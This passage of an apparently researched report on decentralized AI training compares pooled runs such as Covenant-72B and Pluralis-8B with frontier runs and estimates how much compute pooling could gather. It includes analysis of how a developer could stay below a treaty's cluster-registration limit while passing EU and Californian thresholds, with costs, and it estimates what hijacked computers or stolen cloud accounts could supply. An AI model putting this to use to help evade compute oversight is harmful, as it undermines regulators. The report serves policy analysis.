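| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.6% | 82.5% | 82.6% |
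| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.0% | 48.0% | 49.4% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous pronouns) | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |

Covenant-72B scores close to both models and used less compute than either, but this comparison doesn't show whether pooling made the model worse, because the training data also differed. Most of Covenant-72B's text came from DCLM, a carefully filtered web collection from 2024 that Meta could not have used for LLaMA 2. The run ended with 14 billion tokens of higher-quality material, about a quarter of it examples of following instructions. Lidin and colleagues suspect that differences in data and training recipes explain the tests on which their model did worse, but those differences could also explain the tests on which it did better. Measuring the effect of pooling would require training the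 same model on the same text in one data center, which nobody has done at 72 billion parameters.

The team then fine-tuned the model for conversation, outside the pooled network. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the chat version scored 26.3%, compared with 19.1% for K2's chat version and 10.7% for LLaMA 2's. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it scored 55.0%, the lowest of the three.

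### Runs on consumer hardware

Pluralis set out to use much smaller machines, and its pipeline method lets a computer with a single gaming GPU take part. The company's first public run, Node0-7.5B, is the one Snewin describes, with 1,700 consumer GPUs. According to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, it processed 36.6 billion tokens, about 3% as many as Covenant-72B.

The next run, Pluralis-8B, processed nearly 14 times as much text in 40 days with only about 100 machines at a time. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues describe in *Agora* (2026) how the company limited outsiders to 60 places and, to make the test hard, turned away nearly all data-center chips. Participants came and went constantly, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures. Around step 40,000, a large group left at the same time. The model's errors rose, then came back down within a few thousand steps without anyone intervening.

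For each unit of peak computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s training a similar model. The quality of the resulting model is harder to judge. Avraham and colleagues were not trying to build a leading model, so they measured quality by training loss, which stayed slightly above that of a reference run in a single cluster. The reference run lasted 27,000 steps, less than half as long as the network's run, and used the same compression methods. The comparison therefore measures the damage from unreliable machines and connections, but not any damage from compression.

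The machines were also more powerful than the term "consumer GPU" suggests. Each needed at least 80 gigabytes of system memory and a download speed of at least 200 megabits a second. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of memory and downloaded at 703 megabits a second. Few home computers have close to that much memory. Many of these machines were probably rented servers with consumer cards, since Pluralis lists cloud providers and GPU marketplaces among its sources.

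Pluralis followed this with a 13-billion-parameter run in September 2026, which it describes as a systems test. The run used less than a sixth of the compute of Pluralis-8B. It was meant to test a new way for machines to find each other and pass work along directly.

Smaller machines have been more useful in post-training. In *RL Post-Training on Macs*, Miahi describes a reinforcement learning run at Pluralis that used 14 Macs in Paris, Zurich, Dublin and Toronto. The Macs worked through biomedical questions that required searching a collection of research papers, while one B200 in a data center used their attempts to adjust LFM2.5-8B-A1B, an already trained model with 8.3 billion parameters. The model's success rate on questions held back from training rose from 29% to 63%. One of the Macs was Miahi's laptop, which he kept using while it contributed.

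The experiment trained an existing small model in one narrow skill. Fourteen Macs were enough to keep the B200 fully occupied, so a larger fleet would have needed more data-center chips too. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 had already divided the work the same way on a larger scale. In both cases, most of the model's ability came from its original developer's training run.

### Models with many parameters and little training

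Two projects claim to have trained models with more parameters than Covenant-72B. One is Orion-100B, from the company Macrocosmos, which also works on Bittensor. Cruz writes in *Orion-100B* that it is, to the company's knowledge, the largest distributed pretraining run over the open internet. The run lasted about two days and covered 1.1 billion tokens before Macrocosmos stopped it to save money. Covenant-72B's training run used about 700 times as much compute.

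Orion ran on 48 A100s in five American data centers, equal to about 15 H100s. At its average speed of 9,000 tokens a second, it would need almost four years to train on as much text as Covenant-72B did. Cruz presents the run as a test of whether the system works at this size. It succeeded at that, with training running at about 65% of the speed Cruz expects from the same chips in one place. The conditions were favorable, though, because Macrocosmos chose uniform hardware and did not admit strangers. In June 2025, the company had opened an earlier version to anyone, with a target of 15 billion parameters, and overload and deliberate attacks brought the system down almost immediately.

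The other claim comes from 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company that says it trained DiLoCoX-107B with China Mobile in July 2025 over ordinary one-gigabit connections. The company calls this the largest decentralized AI model on record, but its press release does not give the number of training tokens, so readers cannot work out how much training took place. In the same release, the company announced that it would retrain the model publicly and release the weights when it finished. In a comparison on its website, 0G Labs fairly describes DiLoCoX as a training framework and Covenant-72B as a working model that people can download.

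### How small and independent were the sources?

Covenant-72B was trained by pooling small professional installations, although BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes it as the work of a few dozen anonymous participants on home internet connections. Each participant ran eight B200s, the equivalent of about 18 H100s and slightly more than the 16 that MIRI's treaty proposal would leave unregistered. Cruz estimates that renting eight B200s costs about $50 an hour, or $96,000 for someone who stayed for 80 days. An average round combined 17 such sources, equivalent to about 300 H100s.

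Pluralis-8B had far smaller contributors, but it relied heavily on Pluralis, the company that organized it. On May 19, 2026, Pluralis' public dashboard showed the company supplying 92% of the network's compute. Outsiders had only just begun to join, so that figure is too high for the run as a whole. Later, Pluralis provided 44 machines: all 24 for the model's first and last stages, and four for each of the five stages in between.

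The figures that Avraham and colleagues give for each stage allow an estimate of Pluralis's share during the main part of the run. The eight machines in the first stage had a combined peak of 4,030 trillion operations a second, or about 504 trillion each. If Pluralis's other 36 machines were the same, it supplied about 56% of the total of 39,749 trillion. The 60 or so outside machines supplied the other 44%, equivalent to about 18 H100s, which is about as much computing power as a single contributor to Covenant-72B added.

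Pluralis also kept control of who took part. It ran the service that admitted new machines, checked their software, assigned them to a stage and issued credentials that soon expired. The company could expel a participant by not renewing its credentials. Only the company's own machines averaged the copies of the weights. Avraham and colleagues accept this central control as a tradeoff for protecting a network of strangers. It also means that the authorities could have stopped the run by going to one company.

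The number of machines or accounts is also a poor guide to the number of people. The simultaneous departure around step 40,000 suggests that some of the machines shared an owner or hosting company. Covenant-72B's figure of at least 70 contributors counts blockchain identities. Lidin and colleagues call it a minimum because an identity can pass from one owner to another, but one owner could also hold several identities.

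### Covenant AI's break with Bittensor

A month after announcing the model, Covenant AI left the network that had trained it. Its founder, Sam Dare, said on April 10, 2026 that Bittensor's decentralization was "theatre" and that its co-founder Jacob Steeves was really in control. According to *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*, an article on the German cryptocurrency news site BTC-ECHO, the company said that it had lost token payments to its subnets and its moderator rights, that its infrastructure had been devalued without its agreement, and that conspicuous token sales had put it under financial pressure during the conflict. At the time, nobody had independently confirmed any of this. Dare also had money at stake. According to BlockEden.xyz, he sold about $10 million worth of TAO within hours of announcing the departure.

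Bittensor's charter, however, commits it to preventing centralized control. After Dare's announcement, participants restarted Covenant AI's three subnets from the public code, without a central operator. BlockEden.xyz, which sells services to blockchain developers, considers this evidence against Dare's charge. Bittensor's supporters could also cite a proposal that Steeves backed ten days after the announcement, which would require subnet owners to lock up tokens for months or years to keep their voting power. Dare had reportedly drafted it before leaving.

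Both accounts could be true. Someone who controls the payments can drive a team out of a network and still be unable to stop others from running the team's published code. The run also had a central point, because new and delayed participants relied on the leading validator's checkpoints to catch up, according to Templar's *Checkpoint One*, a set of notes from the team behind the run. A government that wanted to stop Covenant-72B during training would have had identifiable people to approach, but their cooperation might not have been enough to end the run.

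The software was easier to replace than the team. A trillion-parameter model was announced for May 2026 on the restarted subnet, but no result seems to have appeared. An open run did start on Bittensor on June 3, with much smaller targets. TAO Daily's *128 Strangers, 5 Minutes, 5 TAO, One Model* gives them as 3 billion parameters and 50 billion tokens, which would take about one five-hundredth of Covenant-72B's compute.

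### The distance to the frontier

Leading developers publish little about the size of their training runs. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* described Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth as the largest model with known training details. Behemoth is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 288 billion of its parameters for each token, and it was trained on more than 30 trillion tokens. This training took at least 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 110 times as much as Covenant-72B.

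The gap to the largest runs is probably wider. BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf* reported in January 2026 that Epoch AI put pooled runs at about a thousandth of the size of frontier models. Covenant-72B, which was still training then, ended up using 1.6 times as much compute as Consilience 40B. Frontier runs grow fivefold a year, according to the same article, so the gap is unlikely to have narrowed much during 2026.

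Even a nonprofit project with one major donor has launched a larger training run than the pooled ones. In September 2026, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026) announced a model that uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token. The model was to train on 18 trillion tokens by December 1, with computing power donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori. That is about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three months, or five times Covenant-72B's total. Bittensor's contributors would have needed about 350 installations of eight B200s, instead of 17, to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 80 days, even if the larger number reduced efficiency no further.

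Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, judged Covenant-72B about as capable as the models that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor of sorts, but the test scores support his assessment. The chat version was trained only on examples without extended reasoning, and it can take in at most 8,192 tokens at once, too few for long tasks that involve many documents or a large codebase. None of its published results suggests that it could give a non-expert serious help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

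## How much compute could be gathered from small sources?

The world has far more AI hardware than any one training run uses, so the size of a pooled run depends on how much of it the organizers can attract, rent or steal. In December 2025, Epoch AI judged how large such a pool could become by looking at the world's stock of AI chips, the largest volunteer computing project so far, and the Bitcoin network.

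### The world's stock of AI chips

Epoch AI estimated the stock of AI chips at 15.7 million H100-equivalents, when the largest data center held about 300,000, or less than 2%. Epoch AI's newer *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were in operation. Epoch AI estimates that the largest site reached 760,000 in May 2026, a little under 4% of everything sold through 2025. These totals are rough, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a margin of error of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. It counts only dedicated AI chips, so gaming cards are an additional supply.

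More than nine-tenths of the stock is therefore outside the largest site, but little of it belongs to small owners. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the stock at the end of 2025. The remaining 29% is about 5.9 million H100-equivalents, and some of that also belongs to large owners, including about 550,000 at SpaceX's two Colossus sites in Memphis.

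Even so, a pool would need only a small share of the 5.9 million H100-equivalents. One percent, or 59,000, running for 100 days at 30% utilization would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 15 times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The owners would still need a reason to lend their hardware.

### What volunteers have contributed

The largest volunteer project to date is Folding@home, which uses people's computers to simulate how proteins move, as an aid to drug research. Its membership surged in March 2020, when it began to study the virus that causes COVID-19. Epoch AI puts its peak speed at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Kryś and colleagues calculate that about 280,000 graphics processors supplied 94% of that speed and 4.8 million ordinary processors (CPUs) supplied the rest. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, by Alexander Long of Pluralis, gives a peak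 half as high.

Epoch AI multiplies the higher figure by 100 days:

2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about the size of the runs that produced GPT-4 and Llama 3, but Epoch AI's calculation counts every operation as useful training. This report adds two adjustments. At 30% utilization, the rate Epoch AI assumes for data centers, the total falls to about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If pooling then wastes five-sixths of that compute, as Epoch AI's extrapolation to 10,000 nodes suggests, the resulting model would be about as good as one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in a single data center. Meta used slightly less than that to train LLaMA-2-70B in 2023.

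This estimate generously assumes that a brief peak would last 100 days. Kryś and colleagues also warn against converting Folding@home's speed directly into AI training speed, because the two kinds of work use hardware very differently.

On the other hand, the Folding@home volunteers' hardware is now old. Their graphics processors averaged about 8 trillion operations a second, less than a hundredth of an H100's speed. The outside machines in the Pluralis-8B run averaged about 0.3 H100-equivalents each. A pool of 280,000 such machines would provide 84,000 H100-equivalents, 34 times Folding@home's peak. But Pluralis set demanding entry requirements, and many of its contributors were probably using rented servers, so the same number of ordinary volunteers would provide less compute.

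### What payment could attract

Epoch AI uses Bitcoin to gauge how much hardware people will build when a network pays them. Bitcoin miners compete to solve numerical puzzles and receive new coins when they succeed. The network makes about 943 × 10¹⁸ guesses per second, and one mining company reports that capacity for each 10¹⁸ guesses per second costs $30 million to build. At that rate, the whole network would cost about $30 billion to build. Mining requires no floating-point arithmetic, so these machines could not be used for AI training. But the same money would build an AI data center of about one gigawatt, which could carry out a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

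Long thinks payment could mobilize much more than this. He agrees that volunteers alone cannot compete, since Folding@home's peak was about a hundredth of the computing power that Meta planned to buy in 2024. But Bitcoin drew an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022, while Meta's 350,000 H100s would draw 0.24 gigawatts. Long concludes that the right incentives can assemble a pool about a hundred times larger than the biggest centrally controlled ones. He proposes to pay contributors, in proportion to the computing they supply, with shares in the model that would entitle them to use it or sell access to it. For this to work, the network must split up the model so that nobody can copy it and sell a cheaper service elsewhere.

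Long compares electricity use, which makes Bitcoin look larger than a comparison in dollars would. Bitcoin's mining hardware cost $30 billion for 17 gigawatts, or less than $2 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts, or about $32 billion per gigawatt. An incentive as strong as Bitcoin's would therefore raise enough money for roughly one data center like that. The companies have also grown since Long wrote in December 2024. A year later, OpenAI alone was using 1.9 gigawatts.

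A much smaller budget would still pay for a large pooled run. About 350 installations of eight B200s, working at the pace of Covenant-72B's contributors, would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 80 days. Renting them would cost $34 million at $96,000 each, the price that Cruz's estimate implies. A run the size of Grok 4's would cost 50 times as much, or $1.7 billion, assuming the added demand did not raise the rental price.

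Recruiting contributors has been harder than these sums suggest. Covenant-72B paid its contributors and still attracted fewer than its schedule assumed. A paid pool also has to offer owners as much as they could earn by renting out their chips, and Epoch AI reports that rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Long points out that owners of large clusters can join a pool too. If the pay were good enough to attract them, much of the pool's compute might not come from small sources.

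### Gaming cards, idle chips and stolen machines

The number of gaming cards in homes matters less than the number with enough memory. Kryś and colleagues called in 2025 for a precise estimate of what consumer hardware could supply. Purchases in China give some indication of the market's size. Technology companies there bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs*, which cites the Financial Times. The companies use them for simpler AI work.

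The best of these gaming cards, the RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes of memory. Training with the usual optimizer takes roughly 11 to 16 gigabytes per billion parameters, depending on the number formats, so one card can train a model of at most 2 to 3 billion parameters by itself. To help train a larger model, it would have to join a pipeline. Running a model at 16 bits takes only 2 gigabytes per billion parameters, so the same card can run a model of up to about 15 billion. Cards like this are becoming scarce. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has stopped making the RTX 5090, and found none for sale below $7,199, compared with a list price of $1,999. The expected replacement at the top of the range has 24 gigabytes.

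Idle chips in data centers would be a better source of compute for training, because they have plenty of memory and fast links to nearby chips. Epoch AI suggested in 2025 that a significant fraction of the world's AI chips might be idle for long periods, but gave no figure. If 1% of the chips in operation were free at any given time, they would amount to 120,000 to 160,000 H100-equivalents. The higher rental prices in 2026 give reason to doubt that much good hardware sits unused, as does Sevilla's (2026) estimate, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, that demand for model output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Most idle chips would also belong to the same few large companies, which could decline to take part.

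Criminals do not need the owner's consent, but most of the computers they could hijack would be of little use for training. Folding@home's CPUs supplied 6% of the project's speed, and estimates of their number range from 1.4 million to 4.8 million. At that rate, a million hijacked computers without graphics processors would equal between 30 and 100 H100s. Newer processors are faster, but each machine would still have too little memory and speed to do much more than run a small model. Hijacked gaming computers could do more, but they would have the same limits as volunteers' graphics cards, and their owners might notice the slowdown.

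Stolen cloud accounts can give access to AI chips that can train models as well as run them. The size of the victim's bill limits how much a thief can use. Eight B200s cost about $1,200 a day to rent, and reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would take 350 of these eight-chip installations for 80 days, at $420,000 a day. A thief is much more likely to get enough compute for a short post-training run than for a main training run.

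The table compares the sources whose size can be roughly estimated. It assumes 100 days of training at 30% utilization and a sixfold loss from pooling for every source. Idle data-center chips should lose less because they would form fewer, larger nodes.

| Supply | H100-equivalents | Training FLOP | Equivalent FLOP in one data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding@home's peak in 2020 | 2,450 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ |
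| 280,000 machines like those in Pluralis-8B | 84,000 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 1% of AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 | 120,000–160,000 | 3–4 × 10²⁶ | 5–7 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 million hijacked computers without graphics processors | 30–100 | 0.8–3 × 10²³ | 1–4 × 10²² |

### Could pooled runs catch up with the largest ones?

Since 2020, the largest pooled runs have grown about 20-fold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the largest runs of any kind about fivefold. If both trends continued, pooled runs would gain on the frontier by a factor of four each year. The time to close the gap would be:

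years = log(gap) ÷ log(20 ÷ 5)

At the end of 2025, the largest pooled run was Consilience 40B, which used 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 1,700 times as much. By the formula, pooled runs would catch up with the frontier in 5.4 years, in 2031, which is close to Epoch AI's figure of five and a half years. Epoch AI's range for frontier growth, fourfold to sixfold a year, gives 4.6 to 6.2 years.

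Epoch AI does not expect pooled training runs to catch up with frontier runs within the decade. Companies at the frontier can afford their own data centers, which train more efficiently, so it expects pooling over the internet to remain a method for smaller firms with less money. It estimates, using Folding@home and Bitcoin as yardsticks, that pooled runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their 2025 size, and says this would let them keep growing 20-fold a year for three to six years. But at that rate they would reach those limits in 1.3 to 2.8 years. Three to six years is about right only for growth of fourfold a year. Epoch AI's estimate therefore implies that pooled runs would run out of hardware well before they caught up.

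The supply of chips sets another limit. Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, and the latest annual figure in Epoch AI's *AI chips* is 2.6-fold. A pool that grew 20-fold a year would need its share of the world's chips to grow six- to eightfold each year. The two trends would meet at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, enough to occupy more than a billion H100s for 100 days. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the world is on course to have about 200 million AI chips at the end of 2028. At least one of the trends, and probably both, will have to slow down.

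Growth in the compute used by pooled runs may already have slowed. The 20-fold annual rate reflects a 600,000-fold increase from a very small base. The 2020 run it implies used less compute than one H100 can perform in 20 minutes. Another year at that rate would have produced a run of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B, which appears to be the largest pooled run so far, used a twelfth of that. One year is weak evidence of a trend when a single project can set a new record, but nothing in 2026 suggests that pooled runs are closing the gap with frontier runs.

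### Why the amount needed keeps falling

A pool could produce a dangerous model without matching the largest companies, because it only has to reach the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous, and the compute needed to reach any fixed level is falling. Barnett puts the decline at a factor of 3 to 60 a year. Suppose a pool could manage the equivalent of 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the Folding@home example, and never grew. To reach Grok 4's level, it would need a 500-fold improvement in methods, which would take 5.7 years at the slow end of Barnett's range and 1.5 years at the fast end. Grok 4 is only an example, and the dangerous level for a given kind of harm could be lower or higher.

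Some of the improvement comes from better data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model that achieves results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The report credits careful selection of the training text, including the removal of duplicates. A pool could use the same approach without extra chips, though similar scores on several benchmarks do not show that the two models are equally capable at other tasks.

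Starting from an open-weight model saves far more compute. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). At fivefold growth a year, frontier training compute increases only about 1.7-fold in four months, while a pool that trains its own model from scratch starts roughly a thousandfold behind. The pool's organizers can download a model that was expensive to train and use their own machines only for post-training. Post-training suits scattered hardware better than the main training run does.

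The gains from pooled post-training are less certain than the savings. Kryś and colleagues cite independent tests in which INTELLECT-2, the largest model post-trained this way at the time, seemed to perform worse than the model it started from. They could not tell whether the pooling or some other flaw in the training caused this. The later experiment with 14 Macs clearly improved its model, but only at one narrow task. Pools that start from open-weight models also depend on companies continuing to release them. Kryś and colleagues argue that if the main providers stopped, pooled training would become a more important way for powerful models to spread. Pools would then have to do the main training run themselves, though they could still use the models already released.

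Large developers can also adopt any method that makes pooled training work better, as Kryś and colleagues point out, and apply it to far more chips. They can even spread their own training across many sites. In 2025, Epoch AI worked out a plan in which a company would build data centers near 23 American power plants and connect them with 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber. The data centers would together draw 10 gigawatts and complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the size of Grok 4's, in about 100 days. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

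The large developers' lead is more reassuring for some dangers than for others. If a model can teach a non-expert to make a biological weapon, a better model in a company's data center does not take that ability away. The lead helps more against cyberattacks, because defenders with stronger models can find and fix weaknesses before a pooled model can exploit them. Kryś and colleagues similarly think governments may not need to intervene in decentralized AI in general if it stays well behind the frontier and defenses improve enough in the meantime.

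## Could a developer pass a legal threshold using only small clusters?

In theory, a developer could. In the most detailed study of the question, Rahman calculates that a developer could reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Union's threshold, with about $31 million of hardware spread over sites too small to require registration under MIRI's treaty proposal. Using the same method, Rahman puts the hardware cost at $1.6 million for 10²⁴ FLOP, above which the treaty would ban training, and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53.

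Nobody is known to have attempted such a run. The figures come from a simulator that Rahman fitted to published experiments and then extended to much larger models and many more nodes.

### The scenario

The well-funded developer in Rahman's scenario installs its chips in nodes of at most 16 H100-equivalents, the treaty proposal's cluster threshold, and connects the nodes over the internet at 100 megabits a second (Mbps). A node might hold 16 H100s, 50 older A100s, or 16 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, which are as fast as H100s but have 144 gigabytes of memory each instead of 80.

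The run can last up to 740 days. This limit comes from an Epoch AI formula based on the idea that a very long run is self-defeating, because a competitor who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will finish first. The longest run worth starting is:

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors for computing power per dollar, the efficiency of training methods, and spending. Today those factors are 1.37, 3 and 3.5, so the sum is 0.31 + 1.10 + 1.25 = 2.67 and T is 0.375 years, or four and a half months. Rahman assumes that the treaty would slow growth to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, which would reduce the sum to 0.49 and lengthen T to just over two years.

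The 740-day run therefore assumes that a treaty has already slowed AI progress. The European and Californian laws apply today, when the same formula allows about 137 days. Finishing the 10²⁵ run in that time would take 5.4 times as many nodes and at least $166 million.

### How the simulator discounts a pooled run

The simulator uses the ordinary formula for training compute with one more factor, an efficiency η:

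equivalent compute = nodes × peak speed of each × time × utilization × η

If η is 0.5, the pooled run makes as much training progress as a run in one data center would with half as many operations. Four kinds of loss reduce η.

Infrequent synchronization carries a penalty that grows with the number of inner steps between synchronizations, H. Slow connections need a large H because the chips would otherwise sit idle while an update is in transit. For the cheapest 10²⁵ FLOP run, H is 19 with 100 Mbps links and 2 with 1 Gbps links.

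Compression also reduces model quality to some degree. Rahman originally assumed that nodes could shrink their updates 16-fold, then raised the figure to 150-fold after the Covenant-72B run. Users of the simulator can choose optimistic, expected or conservative values for the reduction in quality.

A further penalty, for replica divergence, rises with the number of replicas. The main evidence for it comes from Charles and colleagues, who fitted a single formula to all their DiLoCo runs with 30 inner steps:

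loss = 19.2 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

N is the number of parameters and M is the number of replicas. Each doubling of M raises the loss by 0.8%, and making up for that takes about 18% more compute.

The last loss arises only when the developer splits the model into a pipeline, where small errors from compressing activations accumulate from stage to stage. With Rahman's conservative values, an eight-stage pipeline keeps 56% of its efficiency, equivalent to losing about 8% of the remaining efficiency at each of the seven boundaries between stages.

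A separate penalty, χ, accounts for limited memory, which forces the developer to train a small model on a very large amount of text. Multiplying the equivalent compute by χ gives the quality-adjusted compute.

### Reproducing the $31 million run

The cheapest way to reach 10²⁵ FLOP over 100 Mbps links uses 34 nodes of 16 GH200s, each holding a complete 160-billion-parameter model. At 8-bit precision, each node peaks at 3.168 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and 740 days is 6.39 × 10⁷ seconds.

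34 × 3.168 × 10¹⁶ × 6.39 × 10⁷ ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at peak speed

6.9 × 10²⁵ × 0.40 utilization ≈ 2.75 × 10²⁵ FLOP performed

2.75 × 10²⁵ × 0.37 (η) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP of equivalent compute

1.0 × 10²⁵ × 0.625 (χ) ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of quality-adjusted compute

The 40% utilization is inferred as the value that reproduces the published result. It also reproduces Rahman's results for most other connection speeds.

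The value of χ reflects how long the model trains. At six operations per parameter per token, 2.75 × 10²⁵ FLOP is enough to train a 160-billion-parameter model on about 29 trillion tokens, or 180 per parameter. That is seven times the simulator's ideal ratio. Without the memory limit, a developer would get a better result from the same number of operations by training a model of about 420 billion parameters on about 11 trillion tokens.

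Thirty-four nodes contain 544 chips, which cost $15.2 million at $28,000 each. Two overhead factors for the equipment around the chips raise the total to $30.7 million, excluding staff, buildings and electricity. Rahman estimates that training the same model in one place would cost about a third as much, so few developers today would pool hardware this way just to avoid regulation.

### Crossing the line and reaching the ability

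| Equivalent compute | Rule with that threshold | Hardware cost | Increase from previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI's treaty proposal (ban) | $1.6 million | |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act (added duties) | $31 million | 19-fold |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 (added duties) | $3.8 billion | 124-fold |

A developer would need almost no pooling to reach the lowest threshold. At Rahman's prices, $1.6 million buys two nodes of 16 H100s each, and one of them running for 740 days would perform 8.1 × 10²³ operations, about four-fifths of the amount at which the ban begins.

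Pooling becomes very inefficient for the largest run in the table, which costs 124 times as much as the run before it but delivers only ten times the equivalent compute. The model improves even less, because quality-adjusted compute rises only 3.3-fold, from 6.4 × 10²⁴ to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the same prices, $3.8 billion would buy about 4,200 nodes of GH200s or 5,400 of A100s. With so many replicas, each additional one contributes little, and the memory in each node is no larger than before.

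A developer who spent $3.8 billion this way would therefore cross the 10²⁶ threshold with a model about as good as one trained centrally on 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is roughly the scale of GPT-4 (2023) and about a twenty-fourth of Grok 4's training compute. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the research describes the possible results as "frontier-level models", but this run does not support that description. Rahman points out that χ penalizes moderate overtraining too heavily, because companies often choose to overtrain small models that will be cheap to run. Even without χ, the run would be equivalent to only a fifth of Grok 4's training compute.

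The legal thresholds are easier to cross than the table suggests, because both thresholds are set in raw operations, while the table lists equivalent compute, after the discount for η. The $31 million run performs 2.75 × 10²⁵ operations, so it would pass the European threshold well before it finished. Thirteen of its 34 nodes, costing about $12 million, could perform 10²⁵ operations in 740 days. About 124 nodes, costing $112 million, could perform 10²⁶ in the same time. The resulting model would be much weaker than the threshold implies, but the legal duties would still apply.

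Regulators could worry too much about such a run, because a model that passes a legal threshold may be no great cause for concern. The $3.8 billion price could also give them false comfort, because the capability they fear may need much less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Can the experiments support these numbers?

Rahman fitted the main penalties to experiments with at most 16 replicas and 16 billion parameters. The simulated runs use models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many replicas. He considers it a robust finding that pooled runs can pass the thresholds, but warns that the exact values above 10²⁶ FLOP are substantially uncertain.

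Other estimates of the 34-node run's efficiency are similar to Rahman's 0.37. Epoch AI's rule of thumb, a 1.5-fold loss for every eightfold increase in nodes, implies 0.50, and the formula from Charles and colleagues implies 0.44. Rahman's estimate is the lowest partly because he also counts losses from compression.

More recent experiments have used far more replicas, though only on small models. *SPICE* (2026) tested a method in which each node exchanges updates with only some of the others. Going from 8 to 128 replicas raised the loss of a 134-million-parameter model by 10.3% when each node contacted four others. The increase was only 1.3% when each node contacted half of the network, but each then had to exchange data with 64 others. The formula from Charles and colleagues predicts a 3.3% rise for the same increase in replicas. Making up for a 10.3% higher loss takes about eight times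 as much compute, compared with 1.3 times for a 1.3% higher loss.

*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* also tested up to 128 replicas, with models of 178 million and 512 million parameters. Loss kept rising as replicas were added, but a better way of averaging their updates limited the increase to 9.7%. Both papers tested more replicas than the $31 million run needs, but with models at least about 300 times smaller.

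The penalty shrinks as models grow, so the size of the model could matter as much as the number of replicas. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that models with up to 9 billion parameters did as well on tests when trained with eight separate learners as when trained the ordinary way. If the trend continues to 160 billion parameters, the simulator underestimates what 34 nodes could do.

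Part of the penalty may also come from how researchers run these experiments. They usually keep the total batch size fixed, so each replica processes less text per step as the number of replicas grows. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) attributes much of the penalty to these smaller shares, because less text per step gives the optimizer a noisier estimate of how to adjust the model. A large run can use larger batches, and Charles and colleagues found that the best total batch size increases with the number of replicas.

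There is very little evidence on training with thousands of replicas. Charles and colleagues tried four formulas for the joint effect of model size and replicas. Unlike the simple formula given above, the one that best predicted their largest tuned model has an exponent on model size that changes in proportion to the number of replicas. This works for one to eight replicas, but with enough of them the exponent would change sign and the formula would predict that larger models do worse than small ones. Charles and colleagues leave open which formula is right. An estimate for 4,000 replicas depends heavily on which one is used, so the $3.8 billion figure is much less certain than the $31 million one.

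The evidence on long gaps between synchronizations is mixed too. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* found that going from 100 inner steps to 1,000 made little difference to a model with 160 million parameters but clearly hurt models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. Charles and colleagues reported the opposite pattern for intervals up to 300 steps. The result at 1,000 steps matters little for a run that synchronizes every 19 steps, but it would count against using very long intervals to make up for a slow connection.

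The evidence is least settled for models split into stages. Avraham and colleagues compressed the signals between stages in both the Pluralis-8B run and its reference run, so comparing the two cannot show how much the compression degrades training. In Rahman's simulator, using the conservative value for this effect instead of the best guess cuts the quality-adjusted compute of a 2,000-node run by 49%.

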